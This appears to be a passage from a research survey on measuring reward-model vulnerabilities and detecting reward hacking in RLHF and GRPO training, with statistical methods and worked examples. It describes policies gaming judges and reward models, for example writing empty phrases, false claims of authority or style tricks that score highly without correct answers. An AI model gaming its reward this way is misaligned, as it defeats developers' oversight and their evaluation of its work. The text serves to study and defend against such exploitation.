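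Generating more responses per prompt gives a more precise success rate for those prompts, but finding out whether the result holds for other prompts requires testing more of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped cases gives unreliable confidence intervals in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that lets the success rate vary between groups.

### Making two rates comparable

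Besides the criterion and the source of ground truth, a report on an attack should state:

- how many candidates the attack generated per prompt, how many times the target scored them, and how much scoring took place in training
- how the attack chose the response that went to the ground truth, or whether any success among the candidates was enough
- how many prompts the researchers started with, how many they removed at each stage and why
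- whether they developed the attack on the same prompts that they used to test it
- the number of successes and the total, with an interval that allows for several cases from one prompt
- the result of the same procedure without the attack.

A complete result might read: "The attack made 50 edits per prompt and kept the one that the target scored highest. The target had ranked 160 of the 200 pairs correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 62 of those 160 (39 percent, 95 percent interval 32 to 46). Using 50 random edits per prompt and the same selection method succeeded on 14 of the 160."

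Two studies may still have used different budgets or denominators. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own comparison, and they warn that readers often can't correct for these differences without detailed records. If researchers publish the target's score and the verdict for every attempt, including those they discarded, others can recalculate the success rate for any smaller budget and any choice of cases.

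## Can a weakness be shown without counting reversed pairs?

Counting reversals only tracks which response scores higher, so it can miss a large change in the scores and include a small one. Suppose the target scores a chosen response 3.0 points above the rejected one, and a few typing errors in the prompt cut this lead to 0.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the chosen response is preferred falls from 0.95 to 0.60, but the count is zero because the ranking stays the same. If another lead falls from 0.05 to −0.05, the count is one, although the probability falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

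*DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models rely less on surface features, rewrites the chosen response to neutralize its formatting, length or tone. It then measures both how much its score lead over the rejected response has changed and whether that lead has become negative.

### How Reward Auditor works

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether a reward model becomes less sure of its correct preferences across a whole set of pairs. They use the Bradley-Terry probability as the target's confidence in the chosen response. For each pair, they calculate it before and after a perturbation, such as typing errors in the prompt, and take the difference:

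difference = confidence before − confidence after

A positive difference is a loss of confidence. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and N the number of pairs, then:

t = mean difference / (s / √N)

effect size = mean difference / s

A paired permutation test shows whether chance could explain the mean difference. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, and each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A program therefore flips the signs at random B times, recalculates t each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed t. If this happens c times, the p-value is:

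p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the observed data as one of the possible arrangements. Without the added 1s, p would be c/B, which could be zero, and the test could raise too many false alarms. With 100 random flips and a 5 percent significance level, it would give a false alarm 5.9 percent of the time.

The table shows an invented example with eight pairs.

| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference |
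|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

Every confidence stays above 0.5, so no pair reverses. The mean difference is 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.087, which gives an effect size of 1.6 and a t of 4.5. Eight differences have 256 possible sign patterns. Only the observed pattern and the one that also makes pair 7 positive give a t this large, so the exact p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With 999 random flips, c would be about 8 and the estimated p-value about 0.009.

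The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that theirs often weren't. It does assume that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the perturbation had no effect.

### Why the result also needs a margin

With enough pairs, even a trivial decline becomes statistically significant. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a study of bias in automated hiring, gives an example with 500 pairs of candidates. One change to the applications shifted the average score by only 0.0074, well within the study's tolerance of 0.02, but the p-value was 0.0032 after correction for multiple tests.

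Zang and colleagues therefore declare a weakness only if the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size is above a margin m. They set no default for m, because the tolerable fall in confidence depends on the use. But they define m as a tolerable fall in average confidence and compare it with the effect size, which is on a different scale. If confidence falls by about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the effect size is 10. If it falls by 0.50 on a tenth of the pairs and doesn't change on the rest, the effect size is only 0.33, although the average fall is five times as large. The effect size shows how consistent the fall is, so the average fall should be reported too.

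*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), a protocol for testing automated decisions, has a stricter rule. The lower limit of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, must exceed a threshold fixed in advance. In the example above, the 95 percent interval for the mean loss runs from about 0.07 to 0.21, so the result would pass with a threshold of 0.05 but not with 0.10. The protocol treats a result that fails as inconclusive, because a small sample can easily miss a real decline.

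### Testing ten perturbations

Zang and colleagues use ten perturbations. Five change the prompt by adding quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a web link or typos. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining translation with added length and formatting.

If a reward model had no weakness and the ten tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5 percent level 40 percent of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared weaknesses that are not real. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

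k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / L

It then declares the k tests with the smallest p-values significant. Suppose the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038, 0.045 and four above 0.1. Six are below 0.05, but the procedure declares only three significant, because the fourth, 0.021, is above its limit of 0.020.

Zang and colleagues use a version that divides each test's limit by a weight, the estimated probability that the perturbation has no effect. If the five smallest p-values all came from changes to the responses and those tests had a weight of 0.5, their limits would double and all five would be significant. This version finds more real weaknesses when they are concentrated in one group. However, its guarantee allows the false discovery rate to exceed the chosen level somewhat.

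### What the audit found

The researchers audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a public test set covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. On the chat pairs, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms reduced that of 20. Fifteen models had significant declines under both prompt and response perturbations. The paper's text gives this figure as 21, but its results table supports 15. Declines were much less common in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

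Four models had no significant decline on the chat pairs. One of them, the second version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, still had effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.19 under three perturbations, so a weakness might well have shown up in a larger sample.

Some of the declines may be justified. A person who asked a question in English might also have a weaker preference between two answers in Chinese, because neither is very useful. In the paper's example of lengthening a response, the original correctly gives Tuesday as the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. If that was the chosen response, the target's confidence in it should fall. As with preference instability, the conclusion depends on whether the edit preserved the true preference.

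The test also compares each perturbed text only with the original, so it can't show whether a decline comes from the particular change or from rewording in general. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of language models' responses to altered prompts, recommends a baseline of ordinary paraphrases that change the same percentage of tokens. On one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against such a baseline. For Reward Auditor, researchers could, for example, compare the loss of confidence under translation with the loss under a complete rewording in English.

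### Does lower confidence predict worse training?

To test whether these declines matter in practice, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. They used each reward model to train two policies from the same Llama-3-8B model, one on ordinary prompts and the other on perturbed prompts, with instructions that led it to write responses with the stylistic changes from the audit. An automatic judge then compared the two policies' answers on logic, accuracy and depth, ignoring style and language. The judge is GPT-5 in the main text but GPT-4o in the appendix.

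The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the less often its perturbed policy beat its ordinary one. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.881, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The change in ranking accuracy under perturbation was a poor predictor of this win rate, with a correlation of −0.261 that was not significant.

This is good evidence that a loss of confidence can matter even when few pairs reverse, but the correlation would probably be weaker elsewhere. Choosing models from the two ends of the range tends to inflate a correlation. The policies also trained on the chat data used in the audit. With only ten models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.56 to −0.97.

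The experiment provides little evidence for the two-part rule, because the researchers set the margin at the largest effect size that was not significant in their own results. With the same number of pairs for every model, t is the effect size multiplied by √N, so larger effects normally have smaller p-values. A margin set this way therefore excludes almost no results that pass the significance test.

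### Measuring lost accuracy

*reWordBench* measures a simpler outcome, the fall in the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It applies 28 transformations to pairs from the original RewardBench and tests ten reward models. In the original mathematics pairs, the chosen response always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent in one case, so the original scores had evidently depended partly on the format.

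A fall in accuracy shows only the net change in rankings. If 15 of 100 pairs change from correct to incorrect and 5 change the other way, accuracy falls by 10 points although 20 rankings changed. *reWordBench* also found transformations that greatly changed the scores with little loss of accuracy, and it describes the measured losses as a lower bound on the effect of the models' brittleness. But a change in raw scores is harmless if both responses' scores move by the same amount.

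The size of the fall can also mislead researchers who compare two reward models. In the study, researchers trained a more robust model by penalizing differences between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

| Test set | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Robust | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
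| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | Robust | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |

On Chat Hard, the robust model's accuracy falls about half as much as the standard model's, but more than half of that improvement comes from its lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the robust model's accuracy also falls less, but it is less accurate both before and after the transformations. The training was still useful for choosing responses. With a language model as judge, outputs produced with the robust model won up to 59 percent of comparisons against those produced with the standard one.

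Reward Auditor has the same limitation. A reward model that gave every response the same score would always have a confidence of 0.5. No perturbation could lower that confidence, so the model would pass every test. Results from both methods therefore need to include the model's original accuracy.

### Testing a proposed bias

The perturbations in these two studies come from a fixed list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to propose what the target might be rewarding. This model reads two responses and describes behaviours that could explain why one scored higher, such as answering the question before giving context. A second language model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.

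For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. The procedure also tends to favour success, because the lower-scored response may rank lower partly because an error happened to reduce its score. An edit that changes this error will raise the score more often than not. Similarly, edits to the higher-scored response will tend to lower its score. Testing random edits of the same size would show how many proposals pass for this reason.

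A behaviour can pass both tests without being a bias, since the target may be right to reward it. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored response contradicts itself on this point. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also improves the response.

To find biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations from pairs where the target reward model disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six candidate biases, including padding, polished language and precise statements of uncertainty. They then trained each of three reward models on examples of the biases found for it. Average accuracy on the benchmark from *HARVE* rose by 7.6 points for FsfairX, 8.5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 1.0 for a small Skywork model. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced more than half of each gain,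 so only the remaining 0.4 to 3.1 points are evidence that the biases found were real.

### From a sensitive reward model to an exploit

None of these measures can show that a particular response is an exploit. Suppose the target scores a chosen response 6 and a rejected one 3. If a perturbation lowers the chosen response's score to 4 or raises the rejected one's to 5, the lead falls from 3 points to 1, and the loss of confidence is the same either way. Only the second case could involve an overrated poor response, which is what an attacker needs, and even then the target still ranks the pair correctly.

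The tests also can't show that an optimiser would find the weakness. The transformations in *reWordBench* are not designed for any particular reward model, and according to the study, attacks optimised against a model would probably do more damage. But a policy that answers English questions in English may never produce the translations that lowered confidence in so many models. Zang and colleagues trained policies but instructed them to use the stylistic changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would have adopted those changes in pursuit of reward.

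The training examples in *RewardExplainer* are closer to a test for exploits. GPT-4o added a suspected bias to a rejected response, and a separate GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better. This left 811 pairs for FsfairX. By the standard criterion, the attack success rate would be the share of those pairs in which the original reward model prefers the rewritten response.

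## When has a policy in training exploited its reward model?

A policy in training writes thousands of responses, and a few of them may meet almost any criterion for a successful attack by chance. To show that the policy has exploited its reward model, researchers have to show either that the quality of its responses fell while the reward rose, or that exploits became more common than they were at the start. Long training alone does not prove exploitation, since the over-optimised policy in the Adv-RM experiment rarely met the strict criterion.

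### Proxy and gold scores over training

The older criterion comes from the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. They fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the initial policy. The researchers set the initial policy's gold score to 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model, and β, which governs the decline, gets smaller as the proxy gets larger. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

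A policy can still be better than it was at the start even if its gold score is falling. By the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero, the initial policy's score, at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling scores highest with about 150 responses per prompt and falls back to the initial policy's score with about 24 million.

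A gap between the two scores is weaker evidence than a fall in the gold score, because noise in the proxy score can produce a gap by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. When the noise has the same variance as the gold score, a 2-point gain in the proxy score brings an average gain of 1 point in the gold score. Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because the policy moved to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

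The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar divergence in programming. They rewarded a model for passing an incomplete set of tests and used the complete set as ground truth. The pass rate on the incomplete set rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete set peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

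### Comparison with the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The definition has two parts:

- The proxy reward and the true reward are positively correlated on the base policy's behaviour.
- After optimization for the proxy reward, the policy has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

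The condition on correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. A policy rewarded for bad answers would learn to give them, but it would not have exploited anything. The other condition sets a threshold for how bad the result must be, so a mediocre policy that still improves on the base policy doesn't count as exploitation.

One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds mean shorter journeys when people drive normally. A policy optimized for speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

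Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the definition on RLHF, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without restraint lowered it to 9.16, which counts as reward hacking. Training with the best-performing penalty on KL divergence raised it to 16.81, which does not count.

However, an average can hide exploitation. Suppose training raises a policy's true reward by 2 points on 90 percent of prompts but lowers it by 10 points on the rest, where the policy writes gibberish. The average true reward still rises by 0.8 points, so this is not reward hacking under the definition.

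An exploit can also leave quality unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which automatically revising a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Checking for a fall in quality or comparing the result with the base policy would not reveal this exploit. If the proxy and true rewards are on the same scale, Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap between them has grown since the start, because a gap at the start may come from poor calibration.

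### High rewards with almost no correct answers

*Reward Under Attack* trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Scores from a process reward model were the only reward, and the researchers separately checked the final answers.

| Process reward model | Reward in training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
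| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent. These figures combine two runs, and the detailed results put the Skywork reward only above 0.8. The conclusion is the same in both cases, since the reward rose greatly and the policy did not learn to solve the problems.

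The Skywork run shows a weakness of comparing a policy with its starting point. Accuracy was near zero throughout, so it could hardly fall, and the run might not count as reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Low accuracy alone is not evidence of exploitation either, because a model this small may be unable to solve AIME problems.

The researchers therefore tested why the policy's reward had risen. On AIME 2025 problems held out of training, the original policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. The wording thus accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43 percent. In an earlier test with a larger Skywork model, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the average reward by only about 0.02 points, so a general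 effect of rewording is unlikely to explain the fall. The other 57 percent of the gain does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the policy still solved almost none of the problems.

Counting individual exploits avoids the problem with averages. Beigi and colleagues call a program a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They put a program that fails only some of the additional tests in a separate category, since it may be an honest attempt. The share of programs that were hacks approached 0.65 late in training.

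### When does exploitation begin?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a more detailed rule for when exploitation starts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The target was an automatic judge that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers listed 14 such patterns and wrote rules to detect them.

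Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. An output counted as an exploit if it met three conditions:

- It fitted one of the 14 patterns and contained no boxed answer or real mathematical work.
- A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, marked it wrong.
- The judge accepted it.

The condition on patterns excludes honest wrong answers that the judge accepted by mistake. For each pattern, exploitation begins when the share of outputs that are exploits is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two successive evaluations. With 200 outputs per evaluation, this means at least ten more exploits than at the start.

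Lyu and colleagues subtract the starting share so that the judge's initial errors don't count as exploitation. Before reinforcement learning, the policy already writes some of these patterns and the judge accepts some of them. Suppose the policy writes a pattern in 4 percent of its outputs and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time. The share of exploits is then 3.6 percent before training begins. The table shows how often we would declare exploitation under different rules over 30 evaluations if this share never changed and all outputs were independent.

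| Rule | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Share of at least 5% at two successive evaluations | 59% |
| Rise of at least 5 points at one evaluation | 11% |
| Rise of at least 5 points at two successive evaluations | 0.5% |

Most of the remaining false alarms would occur because the starting share happened to be unusually low. Sampling more outputs before training would make these false alarms even rarer.

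The results do not depend much on the exact threshold. In the 24 runs with the study's four main judges, nine patterns counted as exploited under the rule. Doubling the threshold to 10 points left the count at nine, while halving the original threshold and requiring only one evaluation raised the count to 12.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead dates the start of exploitation to the first step at which at least half of a policy's responses are exploits. If the share of exploits is 4 percent at the start, 10 percent from step 100 and 50 percent at step 250, exploitation begins at step 100 by the 5-point rule and at step 250 by the *SimHack* rule.

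Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in an automatic judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They counted the bias as exploited only when there was a gap between the scores with and without the bonus and high-scoring outputs often used the shortcut. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two criteria and reported the range of results. In one run, the start of exploitation ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds.

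### Flaws that exist and flaws that training finds

A probe, such as showing a judge a list of worthless answers, reveals what the judge accepts. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy also writes it. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training, and multiplied them by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

exposure = 256 × frequency of the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

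In one run, the starting policy wrote a false claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") in 2.13 percent of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61 percent of the time. The policy wrote an empty promise of a proof in only 0.59 percent, but the judge accepted that 90 percent of the time. The claim of authority had an exposure of 3.3, and the promise of a proof had an exposure of 1.35. During training, the policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the promise of a proof was more likely to fool the judge.

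The patterns were far too rare in the original policy for such a test. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, so even if the judge accepted every one, there would be fewer than 0.03 rewarded exploits per step on average. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on data in which each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They rotated these percentages between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on its acceptance rate.

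Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from policies with added patterns and three from policies without them. The policy exploited its reward model in 12 of the 33 runs and in none of the other three. The table shows how often each measure would have picked the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Pattern with the highest value before training | Exploited first, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
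| Judge's acceptance rate | 6 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses | 2 |

The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs provide better evidence, because each had its own starting policy and only two added patterns. The researchers also recorded their predictions in advance. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. In another four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched the flaw, and the prediction from exposure was correct in three.

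The difficulty of the prompts also mattered. All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. In a GRPO group of eight responses, of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted response gets an advantage (its weight in training) of:

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of responses on hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64 percent, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore influences training much more when most of the policy's honest attempts fail, and the same flaw may do no harm on easier prompts.

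Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. The acceptance rate becomes more important once most responses are exploits, because a pattern then becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than its competitors.

Other experiments suggest that a flaw can exist without the policy finding it during training. Wang and colleagues planted a bias in each of eight training set-ups, and in two of them the policy never exploited it. They think the favoured behaviour was too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover it in time.

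Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared judges for mathematics answers and found that fine-tuning one for greater accuracy made it more vulnerable to exploitation in training. They detected the exploitation by comparing the judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on hard problems. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one, so accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to which judge a policy will exploit.

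Probes can also miss a flaw that a policy exploits in training. Before training any policies, *Reward Under Attack* searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise a process reward model's scores for flawed solutions. The search failed against the Qwen model, where its best 100-token sequence lowered the average score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. But a policy trained on that model reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps. The model scores a solution by its worst step, so adding tokens to a flawed solution doesn't raise its score much, but the policy could leave out the mathematics altogether.

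Defending against probes may still help in training. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to resist several of their text attacks, then used these reward models to train language models by RLHF. The resulting policies tended to drift less from the initial model than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and an automatic judge preferred them. The comparison did not count exploits, so this is indirect evidence of less exploitation.

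When exploitation will begin is harder to predict than which flaw the policy will exploit first. In *SimHack*, which studied programming tasks, a policy that started with more exploits sometimes took longer to reach the 50 percent mark. The timing varied with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt, and also between repeated runs with the same settings. A low starting rate therefore can't guarantee a safe number of training steps. Lyu and colleagues' own forecasts were wide. For one run, they predicted that exploitation would begin between steps 44 and 153, and it began at step 60. These findings don't contradict the results on exposure, which compare patterns within a single run.

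The evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics, with patterns that the researchers had added. In the main runs, these patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. A larger policy might find an exploit that is not on the list, and the onset rule would not detect it. A growing gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy could still reveal the exploit, so researchers should track that gap as well.

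The exposure formula also needs a judge that accepts or rejects answers. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, researchers could instead count how often a pattern scores above the baseline average for its prompt, but the study did not test this.

Without added patterns, exploits are so rare that their frequencies are hard to measure. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate them by starting the policy's responses with reasoning that makes an exploit more likely, then correcting for the higher rate. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.
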